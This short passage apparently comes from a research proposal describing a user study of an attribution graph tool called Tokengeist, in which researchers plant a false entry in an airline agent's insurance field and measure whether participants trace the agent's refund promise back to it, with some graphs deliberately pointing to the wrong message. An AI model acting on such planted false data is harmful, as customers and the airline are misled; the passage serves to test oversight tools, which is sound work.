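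For the airline agent, researchers could put a false entry in the insurance field. They could give some participants the conversation alone and others the conversation with Tokengeist's graph, then measure how many people in each group trace the refund promise to the false entry and how long it takes them. Some of the graphs should point to the wrong message, to test whether readers notice the error or follow the arrows anyway.
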